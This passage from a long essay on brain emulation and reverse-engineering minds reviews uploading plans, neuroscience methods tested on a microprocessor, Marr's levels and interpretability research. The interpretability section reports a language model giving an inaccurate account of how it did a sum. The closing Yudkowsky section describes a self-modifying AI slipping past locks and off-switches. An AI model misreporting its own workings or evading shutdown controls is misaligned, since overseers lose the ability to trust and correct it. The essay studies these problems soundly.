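Anders Sandberg, a leading proponent of emulation, has a similar worry. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion with Davidad and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart, Sandberg imagines scanning a piece of living tissue, simulating it and getting the wrong answer. The cause might be a bug in the simulator, a bad scan or a bad original recording. If all of these check out, the model may be missing some kind of signal that nobody thought to look for. Sandberg fears that a project could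 then get stuck in "endless parameter-fiddling", because a flexible enough model can fit the data very well and still be wrong.

Sandberg proposes a partial remedy he calls a "neural pretty printer". Researchers would take an artificial network whose computation they already know, translate it into realistic model neurons, fold these into the shape of a piece of tissue and generate a fake scan. They would then test whether their methods could recover the original computation. This would catch many faults in scanning and software, but it couldn't reveal a signal the researchers had overlooked, because the fake tissue would contain only the signals they put in.

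### Davidad's reply: fit the parts to data

Byrnes wrote the essay in response to a plan by Davidad to emulate the human brain without relying on a theory of what its circuits are for. Davidad thought it might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. Researchers would grow organoids, small lumps of human brain tissue, and record the activity of their cells. They would then slice up and scan the same organoids, and train a machine-learning system to predict the activity from the scans. Once the system could do this for organoids it hadn't been trained on, they would apply it to the scan of a whole human brain.

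This is a good answer to part of the argument about repair. Long before they have an emulated brain that can talk, researchers can look for faults in a model of a small piece of tissue in which they have measured every cell. They can tell that a neuron in the model fires at the wrong time without knowing what the neuron is for.

Organoids are a limited test, however. The discussion's host points out that an organoid isn't really doing anything, so there is no skill or memory to look for in the copy. An organoid also never nurses young or gets food poisoning, so a model could predict its activity almost perfectly and contain none of the slow or rarely used mechanisms on Byrnes's list.

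Davidad argues that most of the slow chemistry can be left out. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time a chemical can cross the gap at a synapse but can't diffuse much further, so every other signal must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes, so he concludes that all the processing behind thought takes place in membranes and synapses. He adds that the scan must show the many different proteins in those membranes, since they turn chemical signals into voltages. He is about 70% confident that these proteins will be an obstacle, and 30% confident that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, will be.

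The argument works for quick reactions, but much thinking takes longer. One reader of the discussion objected that we mostly care about what people can do in five minutes or more, and that this may depend on changes that aren't electrical. Another pointed out that some learning in the worm requires neurons to make new proteins over several hours. Davidad largely conceded the point about learning, saying that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. The host recalled Davidad comparing such an upload to H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories.

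To gauge how useful such an upload would be, the host imagined scanning a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam and running a copy that can't change its synapses. The host guessed that the copy would do about as well as the student. Byrnes had no firm view, but thought that the student had done most of the figuring out during the months of practice beforehand. A frozen copy of a great physicist might know a lot of string theory and still be unable to write the next important paper. In 2023 Byrnes compared frozen uploads unfavourably with GPT-4, which already existed, and AI models have improved enormously since then.

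Davidad's optimism is still some evidence that uploading is feasible, because he had worked on emulating the worm himself and knew how badly that had gone. Byrnes cites this as a reason not to treat the worm as proof that human uploads are far off. But Davidad was hopeful that an upload could be made, not that it would help much with the dangers of AI, and he was no longer pursuing the idea.

Another reply avoids both the neuroscience and the copying of parts. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed filling a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, then training a neural network to make a simulated mouse behave like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first one's parameters from brain scans. This might well work, but the result would be a functional copy, which imitates behaviour without reproducing the parts that cause it. Davidad's objection to training on brain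 recordings also applies here, since a network that matches the data can still go wrong in situations the data didn't cover. Byrnes has made a related point that if you never recalled your first kiss while the equipment was running, a network trained on the recordings couldn't reproduce that memory. The memory may still be in the synapses, where a scan could find it.

Schons reverses the order and treats emulations as tools for discovering how brains compute. Researchers can stop a model, change one connection and run it again, which they can't do with an animal. That is a good reason to build models before anyone understands the brain, but only if the models already work well enough to trust.

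### Rebuilding the learning algorithms

Byrnes is much more hopeful about building AI from what neuroscience finds. An earlier essay by Byrnes, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Its title sounds contradictory because "understanding the brain" can refer to two very different jobs. One is to explain every calculation in a nervous system and how the cells carry it out. The other is to find out how people do certain things, such as hold a conversation or invent a machine.

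Byrnes thinks the first job may never be finished. Evolution can use any available physical effect, as it did even in Adrian Thompson's chip circuit of just 37 logic gates. A neuron has dozens of side effects that evolution could use in the same way. Byrnes notes, for example, that a dendrite is also a spring. Some circuits may therefore have no explanation shorter than a full simulation.

The essay also takes examples of inscrutability from mathematics. One was the question of how much a five-state Turing machine, a simple kind of computer program, can write before it stops, which researchers answered in 2024. Just because nobody has explained something yet doesn't mean nobody will, although a proof doesn't always explain much and a brain is harder to examine than a short program.

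The second job is easier because, Byrnes argues, a circuit can be extremely complicated while the useful thing it does is simple. Researchers have spent decades studying the mechanism of the crab's stomach neurons, for example, but those neurons produce a rhythm, which a programmer can produce with one line of Python. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit helps them do that, it should be possible to explain it in terms of those regularities, and then to write ordinary code that does the same thing.

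Byrnes is most confident of this for the neocortex, the folded sheet that makes up most of the human brain's surface. He sees it as a fairly uniform learning machine that builds a predictive model of the world and uses that model to choose actions that bring reward. Anything it does to perform better must help in a way an engineer could recognise, such as making its predictions more accurate or its searches smarter.

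Byrnes thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus contain our instincts, which are harder to explain. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others. Evolution would have kept it, but it would have no neat purpose. Byrnes therefore reaches the odd conclusion that the key principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than those of a worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once every five generations, whereas researchers studying human intelligence at least know which abilities they are trying to explain.

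This resembles Hanson's argument that the brain's signals are largely separate from the rest of its physics. Both Hanson and Byrnes expect to find something simple beneath the brain's complexity. Hanson looks for it in how each cell handles signals, and Byrnes in what whole circuits achieve. The evidence from crab neurons favours Byrnes, because complicated cells produce a simple rhythm.

But the argument supports brain-like AI much better than it supports uploading. An engineer building an AI can leave out any instinct that is too hard to understand, but someone who wants to upload a particular person can't, because these instincts shape what the person wants and feels. Byrnes accepts this, and in 2021 guessed that emulation was about 100 years away, but wouldn't rule out AI built on the brain's algorithms within 20 or 30. Byrnes also acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the study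 of the brain to take centuries, and describes the more hopeful view of the neocortex as a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that anyone trying to emulate a brain would learn enough about its learning algorithms to build brain-like AI along the way, and that somebody would presumably build it before the emulation was ready.

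### Flourish and the "core algorithm"

A company called Flourish is now trying something close to this programme. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who has started several companies, pitched it to Jeff Bezos in December 2025. By June 2026 they had raised $500 million at a reported valuation of $2.5 billion. According to Wired's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain’s ‘Core Algorithm’* (2026), Bezos invested $50 million after reading a two-page proposal and later almost doubled his investment.

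Reardon complains that current AI needs too much power and too much data. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a single chip in a cluster that trains AI models uses more than 30 times as much. Reardon also says that a baby learns English from a couple of hundred thousand utterances, whereas a language model has to read practically everything. This comparison leaves out what the baby sees and touches, and whatever it inherited. Flourish wants to build a system that runs on 50 watts or less and keeps learning as it works.

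To find out how brains manage this, the company is bringing neuroscientists and AI researchers together in one building with its own laboratory and electron microscopes. They are focusing on cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that recur across the cortex, which one of the company's scientists calls "the canonical computational unit" of the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) says a breakthrough is expected in five years, while Chowdhry, in *Flourish*, gives five to ten years for the whole effort. In the meantime, the company plans to sell models that learn continuously on consumer devices and is working on memory systems inspired by the hippocampus.

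Energy matters much less to Byrnes than to Reardon. Byrnes roughly estimates that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost more per hour than a minimum-wage worker. That much power is about 200 kilowatts, which would cost $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so the estimate is about right. An AI that matched a person could therefore be worth running long before its power use fell to 50 watts.

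There is also some doubt about whether a core algorithm exists. The idea that the cortex consists of one circuit repeated many times goes back to the 1970s. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean wrote in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) that nearly four decades later there was still no consensus on whether such a circuit exists. In *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, the speaker described the strong version of the idea, in which all of the neocortex works on the same few principles and areas differ because they receive different inputs. The speaker expected the objection that nobody really believes this, and brought quotations to show that people do.

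If the sceptics are right, that weakens Flourish's pitch more than the general approach. Byrnes likes the idea of a uniform cortex, but the argument about useful circuits would still work if there were fifty algorithms to find, and Byrnes's own upper limit for the whole brain allows for hundreds or more. Adam Marblestone, one of the three sceptics of 2014, still thinks AI researchers have plenty to learn from the brain. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone* discusses how the genome can specify what a brain should find rewarding, which is a question about the instincts as well as the cortex. Flourish could also succeed more modestly, since a better memory system would be worth having even if the columns turned out not to share an algorithm. None of this would produce an upload, because the company isn't trying to copy anyone's brain.

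### A human connectome first

Byrnes and the people who favour copying agree that the first step is to map the connections of a human brain and record as much other information about it as possible. Byrnes expects this to be the slow and expensive part, perhaps requiring warehouses full of microscopes, and sees the disagreement about what comes next as another reason not to delay it.

Davidad has estimated the cost. His method uses expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue so that a light microscope can pick out much finer detail, and coloured tags that show where each kind of membrane protein is. The tissue grows elevenfold in each direction, and he allows ten years, or about 3 × 10⁸ seconds:

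- Volume to image: 1,400 cm³ × 11³ ≈ 1.9 m³
- Imaging time at 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second: about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds on one microscope
- Microscopes needed: about 600,000
- Cost at $200,000 each: about $120 billion

Imaging with powerful X-rays from a particle accelerator could cost about $3 billion, by a similar estimate, but X-rays can distinguish very few tags. They would be enough if researchers could infer the proteins from the size and shape of cells and synapses. To find out whether this inference works, researchers must first measure the proteins directly in samples from every area of the brain.

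Byrnes's plan seems more forgiving, because once researchers have worked out how the brain functions, they go back and measure whatever the first scan missed. If the goal is to learn how human brains work, they can take these measurements from any other human brain. But scanning destroys the tissue, so it may be too late to take them from the person who was scanned. Anyone hoping to upload a particular person therefore needs to know which chemicals matter before that person's brain is scanned.

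## The case that taking a brain apart will not explain the mind

Byrnes's plan depends on neuroscientists working out what the brain's circuits do. They usually try to do this by recording from the brain's parts, tracing how the parts connect, and damaging some to see what changes. Several critics doubt that these methods will ever explain how a brain thinks, however much data they produce.

### Turing's small program

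The hardest version of the task is to work out what a system is doing by watching only its behaviour. Turing (1950) described such a case while answering people who thought humans couldn't be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person might do. He agreed that nobody could write down a complete set of rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", but argued that a person's body might still obey a complete set of natural laws that nobody had found.

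To show how hard such laws can be to find, Turing described a program he had written for the computer at Manchester, which used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried, and he thought a thousand years was a reasonable time to allow them.

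There are 10¹⁶ possible sixteen-figure inputs, so a thousand years of questions would cover fewer than two in a million. But the main obstacle is the number of possible programs. Even if each unit of storage held a single binary digit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, of them. Each reply carries about 53 binary digits of information, so twenty replies might be enough in principle to identify the right program, but nobody could search through that many candidates to find it.

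Turing concluded only that failing to find laws of behaviour doesn't prove there are none. In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) extend his example to neuroscience. They argue that the brain should take even longer to work out, because it receives tens of thousands of inputs and does far more complicated calculations than any single programmer could write. They credit this step to Turing, although his paper doesn't contain it.

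Thwaites and colleagues think that finding the brain's equations would take hopelessly long, even though neuroscientists can look inside it. They accept that looking inside helps. Someone who could measure the charge on different components of the Manchester computer would have far fewer programs to consider, and a modern supercomputer could test thousands of candidates a second. But somebody usually has to think of an equation before a computer can test it, and hardly anyone has proposed equations for recognising a face or understanding a sentence. Three of the most popular searches in the Kymata Atlas, a Cambridge database of equations for brain processes, are "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", which nobody has managed to describe in an equation. Thwaites and colleagues add that there are so many possible equations that better scanners and faster computers will make little difference.

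Looking inside the brain helps more than this last point implies. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, and each step could follow any of a thousand rules. Someone who sees only the final answer has to choose among 10³⁰ combinations of rules, while someone who sees the result of every step can identify the rules one at a time, testing at most 10,000. Neuroscientists can't yet take full advantage of this, because they can't record every step and may not have thought of the right rule.

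Turing's program may also be an unusually bad guide to brains. Like a good cipher, it seems designed to give unpredictable answers. Animals mostly respond to similar situations in similar ways, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

Thwaites and colleagues think neuroscientists should keep modelling. They recommend modelling the processes that matter for a particular illness or device, and looking for basic principles of the cortex that would narrow the search. They contrast this with the Human Brain Project, which received €1 billion from the European Commission to model the brain and had to reduce its ambitions after widespread criticism from scientists.

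### A broken radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik thought his field had trouble explaining things even when it could take them apart. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet they seemed to understand it less as the facts piled up. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik looked for the reason by imagining how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

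The biologists would first get a grant to buy many identical working radios, then open them and sort the parts by colour and shape. They would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see which damage stopped the music. One of them would discover a wire that the radio can't play without. The wire leads to a long extendable rod, and they would name this rod the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory would find that some radios don't need the rod but do need an object made of graphite. The two groups would argue until someone found a switch that selects between the two parts, which are presumably aerials for different wavebands.

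Eventually the biologists would know every part, every connection and what happens when each part is removed. If a component had burned out, they could see that it had turned black and replace it. But if several components were out of tune, this knowledge wouldn't help, because a part's tuning doesn't show in its appearance or its connections. Researchers trying to emulate a brain from a connectome have the same problem.

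Lazebnik was nearly certain that a trained repairman could fix the radio, and he thought repairmen and biologists differed in the language they used. An engineer's circuit diagram follows standard rules and includes the important numbers, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, so other engineers can calculate what the circuit should do. Biologists draw the protein they study with arrows connecting it to everything else in the diagram, and write that one component "appears to control" another.

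Some colleagues objected that cells were too complex for an engineer's methods. He replied that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one. Others thought living things were fundamentally different from machines, and he compared them to the scientists who were shocked two centuries ago when a chemist made urea without a living organism. To those who said biologists knew too little to build formal models, he answered that a model helps people discover what they don't know. For example, when biochemists measured a rate that differed from the one they had calculated, the difference could lead them to an undiscovered enzyme.

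That last answer is a good one, and it offers some comfort to anyone repairing a faulty brain model. But the radio story is a thought experiment. Lazebnik decided in advance that the biologists would fail, and nobody tested the repairman either. In a caption, he admits that the radio is still broken, partly because the diagram was lost. Biologists have never had an equivalent diagram. He also objects less to taking things apart than to describing the results too vaguely to calculate with, and people who build numerical models of neurons would agree with him.

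### Neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording ran a test on a machine that engineers understand completely, treating the MOS 6502 processor as if it were a brain. This processor, or a nearly identical version of it, ran the Apple I and the Atari games console.

A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring, much as connectomics laboratories do with brain tissue. The map showed 3,510 transistors, tiny electronic switches, and a simulation based on it was accurate enough to run old video games. The simulation let Jonas and Kording read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, a level of detail no neuroscientist has for a brain.

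The chip's "behaviours" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation ran the first ten seconds of each with nobody playing, because it was too slow and had no joystick.

Engineering students learn that a chip like this fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The chip then either moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped neuroscience's methods would produce this kind of explanation.

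Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording ran a much cleaner version of this experiment on the chip. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
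| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the map.) Each of the 186 transistors helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game happened to need during start-up and the others didn't. Calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be misleading, and the list would probably be different with other games.

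A tuning curve plots how often a neuron fires against some feature of what the animal is seeing or doing. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and plotted the spikes against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at a particular brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. The transistors' activity and the picture probably both changed as the game moved between stages.

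Researchers used a statistical method to sort the transistors in one region of a chip into types, based on their connections. Some of the types corresponded to real jobs, such as storing a value or reversing a signal. However, the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the types reflected different positions in a circuit. Knowing these positions didn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

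In a sample of 64 transistors, the activity of any two was only weakly correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them would switch together. Real neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. Although the interactions on the chip are very simple, the statistics did not show what those interactions were for.

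Jonas and Kording also averaged the chip's activity over small regions, to imitate an electrode that picks up many neurons at once. Different regions had different rhythms, and the overall mix of frequencies resembled that of a brain. Some researchers think such rhythms help brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are a by-product of repeated operations.

**Causality analysis.** They then used these regional averages to work out which parts of the chip influence which others. Their method, Granger causality, compares two ways of predicting a signal *Y*. One uses only the past of *Y*, and the other also uses the past of another signal *X*:

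*Y*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ · *Y*(*t* − *i*) + *e*₁(*t*)

*Y*(*t*) = Σ *c*ᵢ · *Y*(*t* − *i*) + Σ *b*ᵢ · *X*(*t* − *i*) + *e*₂(*t*)

If the errors *e*₂ are reliably smaller than *e*₁, then *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. Jonas and Kording used the previous 20 time steps and a version of the test that accounts for the other recorded regions.

Some of the results were right, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But the analysis of Donkey Kong also showed two parts of the instruction decoder communicating, when they work independently. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's real influence on the other registers. The method can go wrong in this way because it measures prediction. If something unrecorded drives two regions, one may help to predict the other without affecting it.

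Finally, they used dimension reduction to compress the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six underlying patterns. If *X* is the table of every transistor's activity over time, the method finds two much smaller tables *W* and *H*, with no negative numbers, such that *X* ≈ *W* · *H*. They compared the six patterns with 25 signals they already knew the chip used. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

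These signals are real and important, so this was arguably the most successful of the methods. But the clock only keeps the parts in step, and someone could know all about it without knowing how the chip adds. The method also assumes that each transistor's activity is a weighted sum of the six patterns, whereas transistors, like neurons, respond nonlinearly.

The results often described the data accurately but fell short as explanations. The chip works through a hierarchy of parts, in which transistors make up gates and gates make up adders, and none of the methods searched for a hierarchy. All the evidence also came from games starting up, which mixes many operations together.

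### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from chips to brains. Neurons are analogue, noisy and slow, and they work in parallel. A typical neuron has thousands of inputs, while a transistor has three terminals. Brains can also reorganise after damage. But many of these differences ought to make the chip easier to understand. It is smaller than almost any brain, it has no randomness, and experimenters can do whatever they like to it. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain, which is more complicated.

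In one respect, though, the chip is harder to study this way than a brain. Engineers designed it to run any program, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's own memory, outside the processor, so no experiment on the transistors alone could have found them. But most neuroscientists think that what a person has learned is stored in the brain's synapses. Jonas and Kording also write that a large mammal's brain has far more specialised parts than the chip does. A neuroscientist may therefore learn more by damaging a region of the brain than by disabling a transistor.

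Another complaint is that they left out better methods. They admit that they chose "classic" methods, the sort that graduate students learn, and that newer ones might reveal more. Better experiments would probably help even more than better statistics. For example, if they had made the chip do the same sum repeatedly, removing transistors would have been much more informative. Neuroscientists do try to design tasks that isolate one ability, although even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement. A good theory would have helped too, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They conclude that neuroscientists wouldn't understand a processor "given the approaches they are currently taking".

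Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a more systematic approach, in which researchers could work out what each module of the chip does, then use the wiring diagram to fit the modules into a hierarchy. To do the same for a brain, they would have to know what its modules are. They understand single neurons fairly well, but not the next level up, and they don't know whether the brain has a hierarchy like a processor's.

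If anything, the experiment slightly supports the idea of copying a brain without understanding it, since Visual6502's copy of the chip ran the games.

### Feathers and flight

Decades earlier, the vision scientist David Marr had given a reason to expect results like these. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, argued that people understand a machine that processes information only if they can explain it at three levels:

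- **Computational theory:** what the machine computes, and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds up prices.
- **Representation and algorithm:** how it represents the information, and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying where necessary.
- **Hardware:** what physically carries out the steps, such as wires and transistors.

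(An earlier working paper, Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels. It separated the choice of an algorithm from its assignment to particular mechanisms.)

The same algorithm can run on very different hardware. A child doing sums on paper may follow the same steps as a cash register, and two engineers built a machine that plays noughts and crosses out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. Knowing the hardware therefore leaves much about the algorithm undetermined, and neither the hardware nor the algorithm explains why the machine does this task rather than another.

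Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. People need aerodynamics to explain the shape of feathers. He also gave an example very close to the microprocessor experiment. He saw no point in trying to understand the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, through the transistors of the IBM 370 computer running it, because that would be too difficult.

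None of this means that measurements are useless. Marr's book praises a long study of how houseflies steer, by Werner Reichardt's group in Tübingen. After 14 years, the group could describe the visual signal that turns a fly to the left or right with a short formula:

*R* = *D*(ψ) − *r*(ψ) · dψ/d*t*

Here ψ is the direction of a target in the fly's view and dψ/d*t* is how fast that direction is changing. *D* tends to keep the target in the centre of the view, and *r* is roughly constant. The rule lets a fly intercept another fly a few inches away, but it would fail with an elephant a hundred yards away because the fly's built-in values suit only small, nearby targets. People found this simple law of an animal's behaviour, although Turing's example might suggest that finding one is hopeless. It surely helped that chasing another fly is a job people can recognise.

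In most of the brain, nobody knows what job a circuit does, so Marr's top level gives researchers little to start from. Even when the task is known, several algorithms could perform it. Marr gave up his first account of how the brain combines the images from two eyes because experiments on human perception counted against it, but he kept his theory of what the brain had to compute.

The levels may also be less separate in brains than in machines. Evolution did not have to produce a brain that people could describe neatly at one level while ignoring the others. The neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas, whom Guest and colleagues quote to disagree with, think it may be impossible to understand cognition without considering how the brain implements it. The milk-releasing neurons that Byrnes describes are an example.

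### Porcelain and mainframes

Guest and colleagues think the plan to reverse-engineer a mind involves a deeper confusion. They compare two historical cases of reverse engineering and argue that researchers who study the mind mix up the methods of the two.

The first case is Chinese porcelain, which Europeans bought for centuries without knowing how to make it. They tried mixtures that included glass, soapstone and animal bones. A workshop in Florence made a soft imitation in about 1575, and Johann Böttger, an alchemist in Saxony, produced true porcelain in 1708. Jesuit letters from China described the process soon afterwards.

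In a case like this, the reverse-engineer is looking for ingredients *I′* and a method *m* that together produce a substance with all the relevant properties of the target *T*:

*m*(*I′*) ≈ *T*

The search is enormous. Fifty possible ingredients allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion, without counting different quantities or firing temperatures. (Guest and colleagues print a figure more than 100,000 times larger.) But every comparison with the original is useful. If a sample is almost translucent enough, a slightly different recipe may work. Each further property that matches is a reason to think the two materials are the same.

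The second case is IBM's System/360, a family of mainframe computers that went on sale in 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to run the software written for it, so they built their own version, called the ES EVM, and produced the first machine in 1971. A clone *c* is equivalent to the target *t* if every program *P* that runs on *t* also runs on *c* and gives the same output for every input *i*:

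*c*(*P*, *i*) = *t*(*P*, *i*)

Machines that behave alike can work differently inside. According to a CIA report, one of the Eastern Bloc computer models had instruction logic that didn't seem to come from any Western machine.

| | Porcelain | System/360 |
|---|---|---|
| What must match | The properties of the material | What the machine does with any program |
| Possible solutions | Between one and three | Infinitely many |
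| How to check | Compare samples | Apply the principles of computing and run test programs |
| Time it took | Centuries | Less than ten years |

It is hard to check that a copied computer matches the original. There is no general procedure for proving that two computers are equivalent, at least if they have unlimited memory, and a failed test program may not show the engineers what to change. The Soviet bloc's engineers avoided much of this difficulty because they had documents, some obtained by spying, that described IBM's instructions and character codes.

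Guest and colleagues object to researchers who describe the mind as a computation but study it as they would a material such as porcelain. Their main examples come from work on artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Schrimpf and colleagues, for instance, cite networks that predict the activity of neurons in the visual areas of monkeys and humans, and treat this as progress towards reverse-engineering the brain. Guest and colleagues reply that such correlations mean little if the brain is a computer. Two identical laptops can hold completely different data in memory, and a laptop and a tiny single-board computer can play the same video on very different hardware.

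This warning is fair, because a network could predict a brain's activity quite well just because both respond to the same pictures, even if they work in different ways. But calling the correlations irrelevant goes too far. Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and measurements from inside the system can help rule some of them out. For example, an algorithm that adds numbers from right to left will have different intermediate results from one that looks the answers up in a table.

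The choice between a substance and a computer also leaves out emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. An emulation doesn't have to be made of the same material as the original, as imitation porcelain does, but its internal states must correspond to the brain's. Visual6502's chip meets that sort of requirement, since each transistor has a counterpart in the software. The Soviet clones of IBM's machines didn't have to match the originals' internal states.

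Guest and colleagues reject reverse engineering for minds and brains altogether. Both historical projects copied things that people had designed, partly by finding out what the original makers knew. Nobody designed the brain, so there are no designer's plans to obtain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposite view, that reverse engineering is close to the definition of cognitive science.

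Part of this dispute is about what "reverse engineering" means. If the term applies only to things people made, nobody can reverse-engineer a brain. But biologists worked out that the heart pumps blood, and what its valves are for, even though nobody designed it. The lack of a designer makes the brain harder to explain, but not impossible.

Guest and colleagues also criticise what they call "makeism", the idea that people understand a mind only if they can build one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas, for example, write that if we fully understood how a mechanism processes information, we should be able to engineer it. Guest and colleagues are right that people can understand things they can't make, such as stars. They are also right that a working model is at most a candidate explanation, because the brain might do the same thing in another way. Still, trying to build something often exposes gaps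 in a theory that looked complete on paper.

### Networks in which every connection is visible

Artificial neural networks are a closer test than the microprocessor because nobody plans their circuits. Engineers choose the overall design, but training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. Researchers can still read every weight, record every unit, and rerun the network with any part changed. If taking these networks apart can't explain them, it is unlikely to explain brains.

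In 2017 Jonas and Kording wrote that researchers had made some progress in understanding neural networks that classify images, but that more complex systems were "completely opaque". Work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has since made these systems less opaque.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published one of the more detailed attempts, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. A single unit in such a network often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to stand in for parts of the first. Its units, called features, more often correspond to one recognisable idea. The researchers could then trace which features affected which others as the model answered a question.

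When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". To check that these features mattered, the researchers replaced them with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than removing transistors gave, because the researchers' hypothesis about what the features represented predicted a specific new answer, not just a failure.

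They also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, its output described the method taught in school, carrying the one. Anyone who relied on that description would have got the algorithm wrong. In Marr's terms, the researchers had learned something about the middle level by looking inside the model.

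The method still has serious limits. The researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. The readable network is also an imperfect substitute, so some mechanisms they found in it might not exist in the original. Neuroscientists face a harder problem because they can't rerun a human brain on the same question with one idea swapped for another.

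There may also be mathematical limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to find the circuit responsible for something a network does. A typical version of the problem is to find the smallest set of units that can produce the behaviour without the rest. A network with only 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the problem are intractable even for simple networks, which means that, under standard assumptions, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. For some versions, even an approximate answer is too hard to guarantee.

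These proofs are about the worst cases, and networks trained on real tasks may be easier to analyse. Adolfi and his co-authors also proved that some more modest questions are tractable. For example, there is an efficient way to find a circuit that produces the behaviour and has at least one unit it can't do without, if the circuit doesn't have to be as small as possible. But such a circuit may include many units that do nothing useful, and researchers would still have to work out what the useful ones do.

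## The case for building friendly AI without emulating a brain

One alternative to taking a mind apart is to build one that its makers understand from the start. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this through the 2000s at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He called the aim Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for people. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features and mental architecture he thought such a system would need.

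Yudkowsky (2006) made a fuller case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He argued that designers should assume the AI can read and rewrite its own code, so they can't rely on locks and off-switches as their main protection. If the AI ever wants to make itself unfriendly, the design has already failed, even if something stops it. The AI's goals therefore have to stay the same through every round of self-improvement. Yudkowsky didn't think engineers could add this to a finished system.

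No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. Engineers avoid this problem by choosing designs whose behaviour they can predict. A civil engineer needs to know that a particular bridge will hold a 30-ton lorry, not whether any random structure would. The brain evolved, so no engineer chose its design to be predictable, and Yudkowsky had several reasons for not wanting to start from it.

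### A small region of possible minds

Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of every possible mind, with all humans inside a tiny circle in one corner and all living things inside a slightly larger one. Two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. Humans are so alike because complicated mental machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone shares it. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them, only one individual in 1,024 will have the whole set. People tend to forget that a mind could lack the machinery they share.

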